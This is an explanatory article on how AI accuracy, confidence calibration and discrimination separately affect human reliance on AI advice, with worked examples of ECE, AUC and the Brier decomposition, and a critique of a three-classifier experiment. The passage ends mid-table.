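# Separating the effects of AI accuracy and confidence calibration on human reliance

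## What do accuracy, calibration and discrimination mean when an AI advises a person?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. The usual examples are medical diagnosis, law enforcement and investment. Many such systems give each recommendation a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is correct. Reliance is the extent to which the person's final decisions follow the AI's recommendations.

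An AI's accuracy and calibration could both change how much people rely on it. Accuracy is the share of its recommendations that are correct, and calibration is how closely its confidence scores match how often it is correct. AI systems that differ in accuracy usually differ in calibration too, so a study that compares two systems may find a difference in people's behaviour without showing which property caused it.

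### The usual experiment

Most research on the question uses a procedure that psychologists developed to study advice between people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces it to the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. In the newer studies, the advisor is an AI.

A typical version comes from Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online participants to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given eight attributes such as age, occupation and years of education. After 20 practice cases, each participant worked through 40 more. In each case the participant first made a prediction alone, then saw information from the AI, then chose one of the two predictions as final, and at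 the end learned whether each had been right. A correct final prediction earned five cents and a wrong one cost two. Half of the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is correct on similar people. The other half saw none. (Some groups in each half had to decide whether to delegate to the AI without seeing its prediction, which is a harsher test of trust.)

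Researchers can use a participant's first answer to see whether the participant changed their mind after seeing the AI's recommendation. If the two agreed from the start, the final answer is little evidence of the AI's influence. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured a switch percentage, the share of disagreements in which the participant adopted the AI's prediction, as well as an agreement percentage, the share of all cases in which the final answer matched the AI's. The display effect is the difference in behaviour between participants who saw confidence scores with the recommendation and those who did not. Participants who saw scores switched more often, chiefly when the score was above 80%, but their joint accuracy (the accuracy of their final decisions) did not improve significantly. The researchers suggested that people and the model found the same cases hard, so when a low score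 led people to rely on their own judgment, that judgment was no better than the model's.

### Accuracy and calibration

Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations. It attaches 60% confidence to 50 of them, and 30 of those are correct. It attaches 80% confidence to the other 50, and 40 of those are correct. In total, 70 of the 100 recommendations are correct, so its accuracy is 70%.

This AI is also perfectly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition in machine learning, which is that a share *p* of all predictions with confidence *p* should be correct, for every value of *p*. Here 60% of the recommendations with a score of 60% are correct, and so are 80% of those with a score of 80%.

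Real systems produce scores such as 0.8137, and hardly any two recommendations share one. Researchers therefore sort the recommendations into groups with similar scores and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that is correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of that gap, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k \, |q_k - p_k|$$

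Here $w_k$ is the share of all recommendations in group *k*, $p_k$ is the average confidence in that group and $q_k$ is the share of the group's recommendations that are correct. For the example AI, both gaps are zero, so the ECE is zero too.

If the scores rise from 60% to 70% and from 80% to 90% while the recommendations stay the same, the accuracy is still 70%, but the calibration error becomes 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.10.

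The altered AI is overconfident because its mean confidence (80%) is higher than its accuracy (70%). An underconfident AI has a mean confidence below its accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) used this comparison to define the experimental groups in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Every group received advice that was 70% accurate, with a mean confidence of 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. Comparing averages is coarser than the ECE, though. If the example AI swapped its two confidence scores, giving 80% on the weaker half and 60% on the stronger, its mean confidence would still equal its accuracy, but each half would be off by 20 points and the ECE would be 0.20.

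### Discrimination

Discrimination means that an AI's confidence scores are higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A person deciding whether to accept a particular recommendation needs this property, and calibration does not guarantee it. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call it metacognitive sensitivity, and forecasters often call it resolution.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example AI made 70 correct recommendations and 30 wrong ones, which gives 2,100 pairs. The correct recommendation has the higher score in 800 pairs, the wrong one does in 300, and the two tie in 1,000, so the AUC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores don't help distinguish right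 recommendations from wrong ones, and 1 means that they separate the two completely. Li and Steyvers warn against confusing this measure with the AUC that machine-learning papers ordinarily report, which measures how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones, such as sick patients from healthy ones.

Adding ten points to every score does not change their order, so the overconfident version of the example AI also has an AUC of 0.62. Discrimination can also fall without any loss of calibration. An AI that gave all 100 recommendations a score of 70%, and got 70 of them right, would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5, so its scores would not help a person decide which recommendations to reject.

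### Why these are separate properties

The Brier score, a measure for evaluating probability forecasts, combines the three properties in one equation. It is the mean squared difference between the AI's confidence score and the result, where a correct recommendation counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower values are better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives the version needed here, which forecasts whether the AI's top answer is correct.

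The derivation is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out in full. In a group with score $p_k$, a share $q_k$ of recommendations is correct and contributes $(1-p_k)^2$ each, while the rest contribute $p_k^2$ each. The group's average is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Averaging over the groups, and writing *a* for the overall accuracy, gives

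$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The reliability term is $\sum_k w_k(q_k-p_k)^2$, the resolution term is $\sum_k w_k(q_k-a)^2$, and the uncertainty term is $a(1-a)$.

Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, and its best value is zero. Resolution grows as the groups differ more in how often they are correct. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. The table applies the split to the four versions of the example AI. All four are 70% accurate, so their uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

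| Scores on the weaker and stronger half | Mean confidence | ECE | AUC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 70% | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 70% and 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 70% and 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 80% and 60% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Raising the scores worsens the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.21, entirely through the reliability term. Giving every recommendation the same score also produces 0.21, but because resolution falls to zero. The Brier score alone therefore cannot distinguish these two AIs, although a person might well use them differently. The last row shows that resolution and AUC also differ. Resolution reflects the difference in accuracy between the two halves, regardless of which has the higher scores, while the AUC drops below 0.5 when the less accurate half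 has the higher scores.

Calibration can also change in trained models while accuracy stays almost the same. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) recalibrated a neural network that forecasts rain by adjusting its probabilities after training. The calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008, while accuracy went from 79.5% to 79.7%. The Brier score improved by only 0.011, so an elevenfold reduction in calibration error can look minor in a summary measure. The experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* used one image classifier with two sets of probabilities. The classifier was about 94% accurate at recognising a type of immature blood cell that can indicate cancer. The original probabilities were too cautious and had a reliability term of 0.036. Recalibration cut this to 0.005 without changing any classifications.

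### No single prediction is calibrated

A single recommendation can be right or wrong, but calibration is a property of a set of recommendations. If an AI attaches 80% to a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, that error doesn't show whether the AI is calibrated, because a calibrated AI is wrong on a fifth of such recommendations. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines any finite set of predictions as calibrated when the probabilities sum to the number of events that occur. On this definition, calibrated predictions tell a user how many events will occur "without telling you which ones". *On Individual Risk* (2014) similarly calls the overall proportion of events that occur "groupist" and the forecast probabilities, whose average should be close to that proportion, "individualist".

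*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that if a forecaster always gives the same output for the same input, no test on a finite dataset can verify that it is calibrated in each individual case, unless the standard for calibration is trivially loose.

In an experiment, the calibration that matters is the AI's calibration on the cases a participant sees, which are often few. Someone who sees ten recommendations with 80% confidence from a perfectly calibrated AI has about a one-in-eight chance of finding six or fewer correct, and could then reasonably conclude that the AI is overconfident. Accuracy also depends on the choice of cases. The main model that Zhang and colleagues trained was 84% accurate on ordinary test data, but the AI in their experiment was 75% accurate, because they deliberately drew equal numbers of cases from each confidence level and so included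 more hard ones.

### The two reliance errors

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts definitions in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Li and colleagues call these misuse and disuse.

To apply these definitions to the example, suppose a person answers all 100 yes-or-no questions before seeing the AI's recommendations. The person agrees with the AI on 60 questions, 45 of which the AI has right, and keeps those answers. On the other 40, the AI is right 25 times, and the person switches to the AI's answer on 15 of those. The AI is wrong on the remaining 15, and the person switches on 6. The person alone was 60% accurate, and the joint accuracy is 69%, just below the AI's 70%.

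The over-reliance rate depends on the definition. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which gives 6 out of 15 for over-reliance and 10 out of 25 for under-reliance, both 40%. If cases of initial agreement count too, the person's final answer matched a wrong recommendation 21 times out of 30, or 70%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases where the person gave up a correct first answer. With two options, this again gives 6 out of 15. With three or more, a person can switch from one wrong answer to another, and only the broader definitions count that as over-reliance.

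### What hangs on the question

Guo and colleagues compared a small image-recognition network of an older design with a much deeper modern one. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. If an experimenter gave one group of people advice from the old network and another group advice from the new one, accuracy and calibration would be confounded. Both would differ between the groups, so the experimenter could not tell which one caused a difference in the outcome.

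The developer of an advice system can make the model more accurate, recalibrate its scores or hide them. Making the model more accurate usually requires new data or new training. Recalibrating it takes far less work because only the scores change, but it makes no recommendation better. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guidebook for product designers, treats whether, when and how to show confidence as a design decision that can affect what users do. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) suggest hiding scores when the calibration error is high, though they note that their experiment, with three classifiers, could not separate calibration from accuracy. In the example, hiding the raised scores would spare users the ten points of exaggeration, but it would also remove their only way to tell the half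 of the recommendations that is right 80% of the time from the half that is right 60% of the time.

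## Why could an experiment with three classifiers not tell accuracy from calibration?

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues tested three classifiers (AI systems that sort images into categories). The joint accuracy of people and classifier fell when people saw the worst classifier's confidence scores and rose when they saw the best classifier's. Because of the fall, the researchers suggested hiding confidence scores when the calibration error is high. But the worst classifier had both the lowest accuracy and the highest calibration error, so either could have caused the fall.

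### The experiment

The researchers recruited 135 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person sorted 192 photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, clock and truck. Each photograph had one of eight levels of visual noise, starting from none. Participants chose a category for the photograph and rated their own confidence as low, medium or high. They then saw the AI's advice and made a final choice. After every photograph, they saw the correct category, so they could learn how good the AI was.

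All three classifiers were versions of VGG-19, an image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. They differed in how much fine-tuning, or further training, they had on noisy images. Classifier A had none and was well below human accuracy. Classifier B had a tenth of one pass through the noisy training images and was near human accuracy, while classifier C had ten full passes and was above it. The figure for human accuracy came from a pilot study with 145 people.

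Each participant worked with one classifier throughout and either saw its scores or did not. The table gives the size of each group and the effect of showing the scores.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with people | Below | Near | Above |
| Participants with scores shown | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| Participants with scores hidden | 24 | 24 | 21 |
| Change in the odds of a correct final answer | −23% | Not significant | +14% |
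| Change in the odds of switching | +56% | +41% | −30% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 60% of final answers were correct with the scores hidden, a 23% cut in the odds would lower that to about 54%, and a 14% increase would raise it to about 63%. Switching means changing the first answer after seeing the advice. With classifier A, people who saw scores switched more often and ended up less accurate than people who saw none. With classifier C, they switched less often and ended up more accurate. Even the worst classifier's advice helped, since final answers were better on average than first answers in all six groups.

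The number of answers makes the evidence for these effects look stronger than it is. The researchers ran a separate regression for each classifier, and besides whether scores appeared, the only factor they describe including is noise level. But each person either saw scores or didn't, and one person's 192 answers are not independent observations. An analysis that allowed for differences between people would probably have wider margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for the gain with classifier C already runs from 2% to 28%.

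Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggested an explanation for each end of the range. With classifier C, the scores may have helped people who were sure of their own answers to set the advice aside when the AI was unsure. Without scores, people had only a general impression of the AI's accuracy and might follow its advice too readily. With classifier A, the researchers suspected that the scores misled people because the calibration error was so high, though they gave no figures for it. They could not separate accuracy from calibration in their own results, so they called for experiments that manipulate the two independently.

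### Why both explanations fit

As an invented example, suppose that the three classifiers are 40%, 60% and 80% accurate, with calibration errors of 30, 20 and 10 percentage points, and that showing the scores changes joint accuracy by −6, 0 and +6 points.

One explanation is that only accuracy matters, and each extra point of accuracy raises the display effect by 0.3 points. Another is that only calibration matters, and each extra point of calibration error lowers the display effect by 0.6 points. Both explanations give display effects of exactly −6, 0 and +6 points for the three classifiers.

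So does any mixture of the two. Write *a* for accuracy, *c* for calibration error and *w* for the weight on accuracy. The mixed explanation is then

$$\text{display effect} = 0.3\,w\,(a-60) + 0.6\,(1-w)\,(20-c)$$

In these three classifiers, calibration error falls by half a point for every point of accuracy, so $c = 50 - a/2$. Substituting this gives $20 - c = (a-60)/2$, and the equation becomes

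$$\text{display effect} = 0.3\,w\,(a-60) + 0.3\,(1-w)\,(a-60) = 0.3\,(a-60)$$

The weight *w* has dropped out, so the data contain no information about it. The choice between explanations still matters a great deal to a developer considering whether to recalibrate classifier A. The last column of the table shows the display effect each explanation implies if A's calibration error fell from 30 to zero while its recommendations stayed the same.

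| Explanation | Weight on accuracy (*w*) | Effects with A, B and C | Effect with A after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only accuracy matters | 1 | −6, 0, +6 | −6 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | −6, 0, +6 | +3 |
| Only calibration matters | 0 | −6, 0, +6 | +12 |
| Accuracy matters more, and calibration error helps | 2 | −6, 0, +6 | −24 |

The explanation in the last row is far-fetched, but it fits the data as well as the others do. The data therefore do not even show whether calibration error is harmful or helpful.

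More participants would not help. With 10,000 people in each group, the researchers would know the three display effects almost exactly, but every row of the table would still fit them. Randomly assigning people to classifiers would let a researcher attribute a difference in behaviour to the classifier as a whole, but attributing it to one property of the classifier requires comparing classifiers, and the experiment has only three.

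Real classifiers would rarely lie on such a perfect line, but a small departure from it hardly helps. Suppose that classifier B's calibration error is 22 instead of 20. If both effects are linear, the equations now have a single solution, in which accuracy explains the whole effect. But if the display effect for B is −1 instead of 0, the solution attributes most of the effect to calibration, and if it is +1, calibration error appears to help people. In an experiment of this size, one point is well within the margin of error. If people's final accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between a group of 23 and a group of 24 would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. A much larger sample would shrink that error, but the answer would still depend on assuming that the effects are linear, because a curve that depends on accuracy alone can pass through any three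 points.

A difference in reliance between noise levels could come from the classifier's accuracy, its calibration or the participant's own uncertainty. Each classifier's accuracy and calibration presumably varied across the noise levels, which would give 24 combinations of the two properties instead of three. But noise makes a classifier less accurate and, unless its confidence falls just as fast, more overconfident at the same time. Noise also makes the task harder for people, and participants switched more often on noisier images.

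### What else differed between the classifiers

Differences in mean confidence could also explain the display effect. In the invented example, suppose that all three classifiers are overconfident at every score. Their mean confidence is then accuracy plus calibration error, or 70%, 80% and 90%. A display effect that rises by 0.6 points for each point of mean confidence fits the results exactly as well as the explanations based on accuracy and calibration.

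The classifiers probably also differed in discrimination, which is how well a classifier's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measured discrimination as AUC, using similar noisy photographs in 16 categories. Their 20 image classifiers came from an earlier dataset and were versions of five networks, including VGG-19, each fine-tuned to four different degrees. At one high noise level, the correlation between accuracy and AUC was 0.90. Classifier C therefore probably had better discrimination than A, which would make its scores more useful even if its calibration were no better.

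When a person disagrees with an AI, switching to its answer tends to lower their accuracy if the AI is usually worse than they are, and raise it if the AI is usually better. If showing scores simply made people more willing to switch, it could therefore do harm with classifier A even if miscalibration played no part. But this cannot explain the results with classifier C, where people who saw scores switched less and did better. There, the scores must have helped them choose when to switch or which answer to switch to.

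The benefit of an AI's advice also depends on how much its errors overlap with the person's. Suppose a person and two classifiers are each right on 60 of 100 images. If one classifier is right on the same 60 images as the person, its advice can never correct a mistake. If the other is right on all 40 images that the person gets wrong, a person who used its advice perfectly would get all 100 right. Fine-tuning on noisy images may change which images a network gets wrong as well as how many, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues did not report the overlap.

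The classifiers may also have produced their scores in different ways. The researchers describe adding a new output layer for the 16 categories to classifiers B and C, but do not mention adding one to A, whose original network sorted images into 1,000 categories. They do not explain how they turned A's output into 16 probabilities, and the method could affect A's calibration.

Finally, showing the scores also revealed more of the AI's answer. Participants in those groups saw all 16 categories in a grid, shaded from white to dark green according to the probability that the classifier gave to each. When the classifier was unsure, several categories were visibly shaded. Participants in the other groups saw only the top category, always in the same dark green. Someone whose first answer was "bear" might learn from the full display that the AI ranked "dog" first but also gave "bear" some probability,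 and someone with no idea might pick the AI's second-ranked category. The display effect combines the influence of the confidence score and these extra candidates. It also includes any effect of the shading itself, since the fixed green was close to the shade that meant near-certainty in the other groups' grids.

Two earlier studies with the same task and network do not fill the gap, because neither showed the advice without the scores. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers gave 132 people advice from one of three classifiers and found that the benefit of advice grew with the classifier's accuracy. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested 75 people who answered before seeing the advice and 60 who saw the advice with the image. In the group that answered first,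 joint accuracy was 56%, 61% and 65% with the worst, middle and best classifier, respectively.

The second of these studies offers some evidence that scores from a weak classifier need not mislead people. Tejeda and colleagues compared how people used the advice with all the ways they could have used it, given their own confidence and the AI's. With the worst classifier, people's average strategy was better than 97% of the alternatives, even though they were told nothing about the classifier's accuracy and had to learn about it from feedback. But that classifier had been fine-tuned as much as classifier B in the 2023 experiment, so its scores may have been better than those of classifier A, which was not fine-tuned.

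### Would more classifiers solve the problem?

Testing many classifiers instead of three could separate the effects of accuracy and calibration. Some would be accurate but poorly calibrated and others well calibrated but inaccurate, so a regression could estimate the effect of each property while holding the other constant. How well this works depends on how strongly the two properties are correlated across real models.

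Accuracy and calibration error are linked partly by arithmetic. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q*. If its accuracy *a* is lower than *q*, its calibration error is simply

$$\text{ECE} = q - a$$

A model that always gives 90% confidence has a calibration error of 30 points if it is 60% accurate, and 10 points if it is 80% accurate. The error shrinks because the model is more accurate, even though its confidence stays the same.

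Language models are often close enough to this case that accuracy and calibration error are linked in practice. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it tested stated an average confidence of 88%, and that their confidence responded too little to the difficulty of the task. Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and models that reason at length with models that do not. Across 40 such comparisons, the difference in accuracy and the difference in calibration error had a correlation of −0.67. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) also finds that more accurate models tend to have lower calibration error, and suggests that most of this improvement comes from their higher accuracy.

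But the link between accuracy and calibration is far from perfect. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), two versions of Meta's Llama model had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions (95.7% and 95.0%) but very different calibration errors (0.123 and 0.039). *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Reasoning may also weaken the link. In the study that found an average confidence of 88%, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being correct averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest.

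Accuracy and discrimination also tend to rise together. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of open language models from older families such as Llama 2 on CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension, and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their accuracy ranged from 39% to 95% and their AUC from 0.50 to 0.81. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.8 across all 33 models and about 0.64 among the 26 that were more than 85% accurate.

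Some pairs of models in this data come close to the contrast an experimenter would want. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 were both about 94% to 95% accurate, but their AUCs were 0.71 and 0.80. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than the company's smaller open model, GPT-oss-20B (90% against 88%), but had a much lower AUC (0.65 against 0.79). *TCMQA* (2026), a test of knowledge of traditional Chinese medicine, reports that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was three times as large in one model as in another of similar accuracy. This is weaker evidence because the two models also spread their confidence over very different ranges, and a wider range makes the gap larger even if the model ranks its answers no better.

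The properties are therefore correlated but not identical, and a regression over many classifiers could separate them statistically. It would need a lot of classifiers. If two properties have a correlation of *r*, the variance of each estimated effect is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

than it would be if they were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.67 the factor is 1.8, and at 0.84 it is 3.4. Suppose that a typical difference in one property changes the display effect by 1 point, and that chance and other causes make the display effect vary by 3 points from one classifier to the next. To estimate that 1 point with a standard error of 0.5, an experimenter would need about 36 classifiers if the properties were unrelated, 65 at a correlation of 0.67 and 122 at 0.84. With about 47 participants per classifier, as in the groups for A and B, that means roughly 1,700, 3,100 or 5,700 people.

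An online study could recruit that many, but the other difficulties would remain. Even if participants are randomly assigned to classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy and calibration are not randomly assigned. Most of the information in the regression would come from unusual models, such as an accurate one with poor calibration, and these may be unusual in other ways. They may come from a particular developer, express confidence in a narrower range or make errors that people find easier to spot. The experimenter can control only for the features they think of and can measure.

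Controlling for discrimination, measured here by AUC, can also remove part of the effect of accuracy, because accuracy can change discrimination directly. Cacioli compared successive models on the questions that the older one had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Between Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.77. The newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly, but its confidence hardly fell on the ones it still got wrong. Its scores became more informative mainly because many confident errors had disappeared. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, by contrast, confidence fell by about 8 points on the remaining errors. A regression that held AUC constant would treat the two improvements alike, so in the Gemma case it would subtract a benefit that came from accuracy.

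The result would also depend on how calibration is measured. Yang and colleagues recalculated calibration in three ways that control for accuracy, for example by using only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The model with the lower ordinary ECE was also better calibrated on all three measures in only 28% of 120 comparisons. An experimenter who ranked classifiers by ordinary ECE could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who used an adjusted measure, even with the same participants and answers.

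Choosing cases so that the classifiers have equal accuracy creates a related problem, because the better classifier must be given harder cases. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, studied language models in English and 16 African languages. Across 287 combinations of model and language, accuracy and AUC lay close to a single curve. On one set of exam questions, the average AUC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions to equalise accuracy, this gap almost vanished, because the models' confidence was also poor at ranking answers to hard questions in English. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty instead, most of the gap remained, but accuracy was no longer equal. In an experiment with people, equalising accuracy by giving the better classifier harder images would leave its users with a harder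 task than everyone else.

A developer could still use a large regression covering a wide range of classifiers to estimate whether showing scores is likely to help with a new classifier of the same kind. The regression could also show whether the reversal that Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found holds beyond three versions of one network. It could not establish what would happen if the developer recalibrated an existing classifier, because recalibration changes the scores but not the accuracy, the errors or their overlap with the user's own errors. A direct test would give different people the same recommendations with different scores.

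## Can accuracy and calibration be varied independently at all?

When different people get the same recommendations with different confidence scores, the amount of confidence they see usually changes along with the AI's calibration, and displayed confidence could affect their behaviour by itself. Careful design cannot fully remove this problem, because overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy.

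*Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) describes calibration as independent of accuracy, meaning that neither guarantees the other. An experiment needs stronger independence, where researchers can change one property without changing anything else that might affect people.

### Accuracy, mean confidence and the gap between them

The signed gap is the AI's mean confidence minus its accuracy. It is positive for an overconfident AI and negative for an underconfident one. In the notation of the ECE, with *m* for mean confidence and *a* for accuracy,

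$$\text{signed gap} = \sum_k w_k\,(p_k - q_k) = m - a$$

The ECE averages the absolute values of the same differences, so it is never smaller than the size of the signed gap. It can be larger if errors in different groups cancel out in the signed gap.

Any two of accuracy, mean confidence and the signed gap determine the third. The table starts from the example AI, which makes 100 recommendations, half with 60% confidence and half with 80%.

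| Change to the AI | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Raise every score by 10 points | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| Make 10 correct recommendations wrong | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Correct 10 wrong recommendations and raise every score by 10 points | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Changing either accuracy or calibration while holding the other fixed also changes the confidence an AI displays. An overconfident AI and a calibrated AI of equal accuracy must display different levels of confidence, as they did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Two calibrated AIs of different accuracy must also display different levels of confidence.

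This affects what a regression can show. Suppose that reliance rises by 0.2 points for each point of accuracy and by 0.5 points for each point of mean confidence. Since *m* equals *a* plus the signed gap *g*, the same relationship has two forms:

$$\text{reliance} = \text{constant} + 0.2a + 0.5m = \text{constant} + 0.7a + 0.5g$$

The 0.5 is the effect of displayed confidence in one version and of overconfidence in the other, and no data could favour either description. The effect of accuracy is 0.2 if displayed confidence stays constant, as when a developer improves a model but leaves its average confidence score where it was. It is 0.7 if the signed gap stays constant, as when the developer recalibrates the model after each improvement.

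Psychologists met the same problem when they studied people's confidence in their own answers. People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of this pattern is an artefact. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a chance error that raises measured accuracy lowers overconfidence by the same amount, and vice versa. They gave an example with four invented sets of answers, each with true accuracy and mean confidence of 75%. If chance moves the measured accuracy to 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, overconfidence becomes −5, +5, −5 and +5 points, a perfect negative correlation with accuracy.

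Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the general condition. In the notation used here, the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is

$$\text{cov}(a,\, m-a) = \text{cov}(a,m) - \text{var}(a)$$

Accuracy and overconfidence are uncorrelated across a set of AIs only if mean confidence rises, on average, by one point for every point of accuracy. An experimenter who chooses such a set must therefore accept a correlation between accuracy and displayed confidence. If accuracy and displayed confidence are uncorrelated instead, the more accurate AIs must be less overconfident on average.

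Merkle also showed that a perfectly calibrated judge will almost always produce the hard-easy effect across tests of limited length. The same would happen to participants who each see a random sample of an AI's recommendations. Suppose a calibrated AI is 70% accurate and each participant sees 40 recommendations with a mean confidence of 70%. A participant who happens to see 31 correct recommendations gets an AI that is 77.5% accurate and underconfident by 7.5 points, while one who sees 25 gets an AI that is 62.5% accurate and overconfident by 7.5 points. Deviations of this size are common because the standard deviation is about 7 points.

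### Calibration as an interaction

An experimenter can still vary accuracy and mean confidence independently of each other. The simplest factorial design combines two levels of each:

| | Mean confidence 60% | Mean confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 60% | No gap | Overconfident by 20 points |
| Accuracy 80% | Underconfident by 20 points | No gap |

The effect of calibration in this design is the interaction between accuracy and confidence, which is the extent to which the effect of confidence depends on accuracy. It is not a main effect, which is a factor's average effect across the levels of the other factor, because each row and each column contains one AI with a gap between confidence and accuracy and one without. To estimate the interaction, the experimenter compares the two AIs on one diagonal with the two on the other.

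Research on witnesses suggests what such an interaction looks like. People generally find witnesses more credible when they are confident and when they are accurate. But in two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it, and the less confident witness could even seem more credible afterward. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, and found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed.

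In a study of AI advice, raising mean confidence from 60% to 80% makes the less accurate AI overconfident but corrects the underconfidence of the more accurate one. If reliance on both AIs rises equally, so that accuracy and confidence don't interact, people are probably responding to the displayed confidence and not to whether the AI's accuracy justifies it.

However, the interaction is a poor measure of overconfidence's effect on reliance, because it averages the effects of overconfidence and underconfidence. If overconfidence raises reliance by 10 points and underconfidence lowers it by 10, the interaction is zero. The interaction is better suited to measuring effects on joint accuracy, which both kinds of miscalibration might reduce.

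An interaction can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose that people switch to the AI's answer in 50% of disagreements when accuracy and confidence are both low, in 75% when either one is high, and in 90% when both are. Switching then averages 70% for the AIs whose confidence matches their accuracy and 75% for the miscalibrated ones, so miscalibration seems to increase switching. But the odds of switching are 1, 3, 3 and 9, so each factor triples the odds and there is no interaction on that scale. A reversal, in which higher confidence helps with an accurate AI and hurts with an inaccurate one, is more convincing because no change of scale that preserves the order of the results can remove the interaction.

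### Changing calibration error without changing mean confidence

The identity leaves some room to vary calibration while holding accuracy fixed, because a signed gap of zero does not require perfect calibration. Suppose the example AI's scores change from 60% and 80% to 50% and 90%, while its recommendations stay the same. Accuracy and mean confidence are both still 70%, and the stronger half still has the higher scores. But each half's confidence now differs from its accuracy by 10 points, so the calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.10.

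More generally, an experimenter can move every score away from the mean by a factor *s*:

$$\text{new score} = m + s \times (\text{old score} - m)$$

The example uses *s* = 2, but any positive value preserves the mean and ranking of the scores. If the AI was originally calibrated, its calibration error becomes |*s* − 1| times the average distance of the old scores from their mean. A value below 1 pulls the scores together and makes them too moderate.

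Stretched scores are too extreme, which is different from being too high. The table compares them with the overconfident scores of 70% and 90%. Its last column gives what *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) calls the implied AUC, the AUC the AI would have if its scores were calibrated.

| Scores on the weaker and stronger half | Mean confidence | ECE | Actual AUC | Implied AUC |
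|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% (calibrated) | 70% | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 70% and 90% (too high) | 80% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
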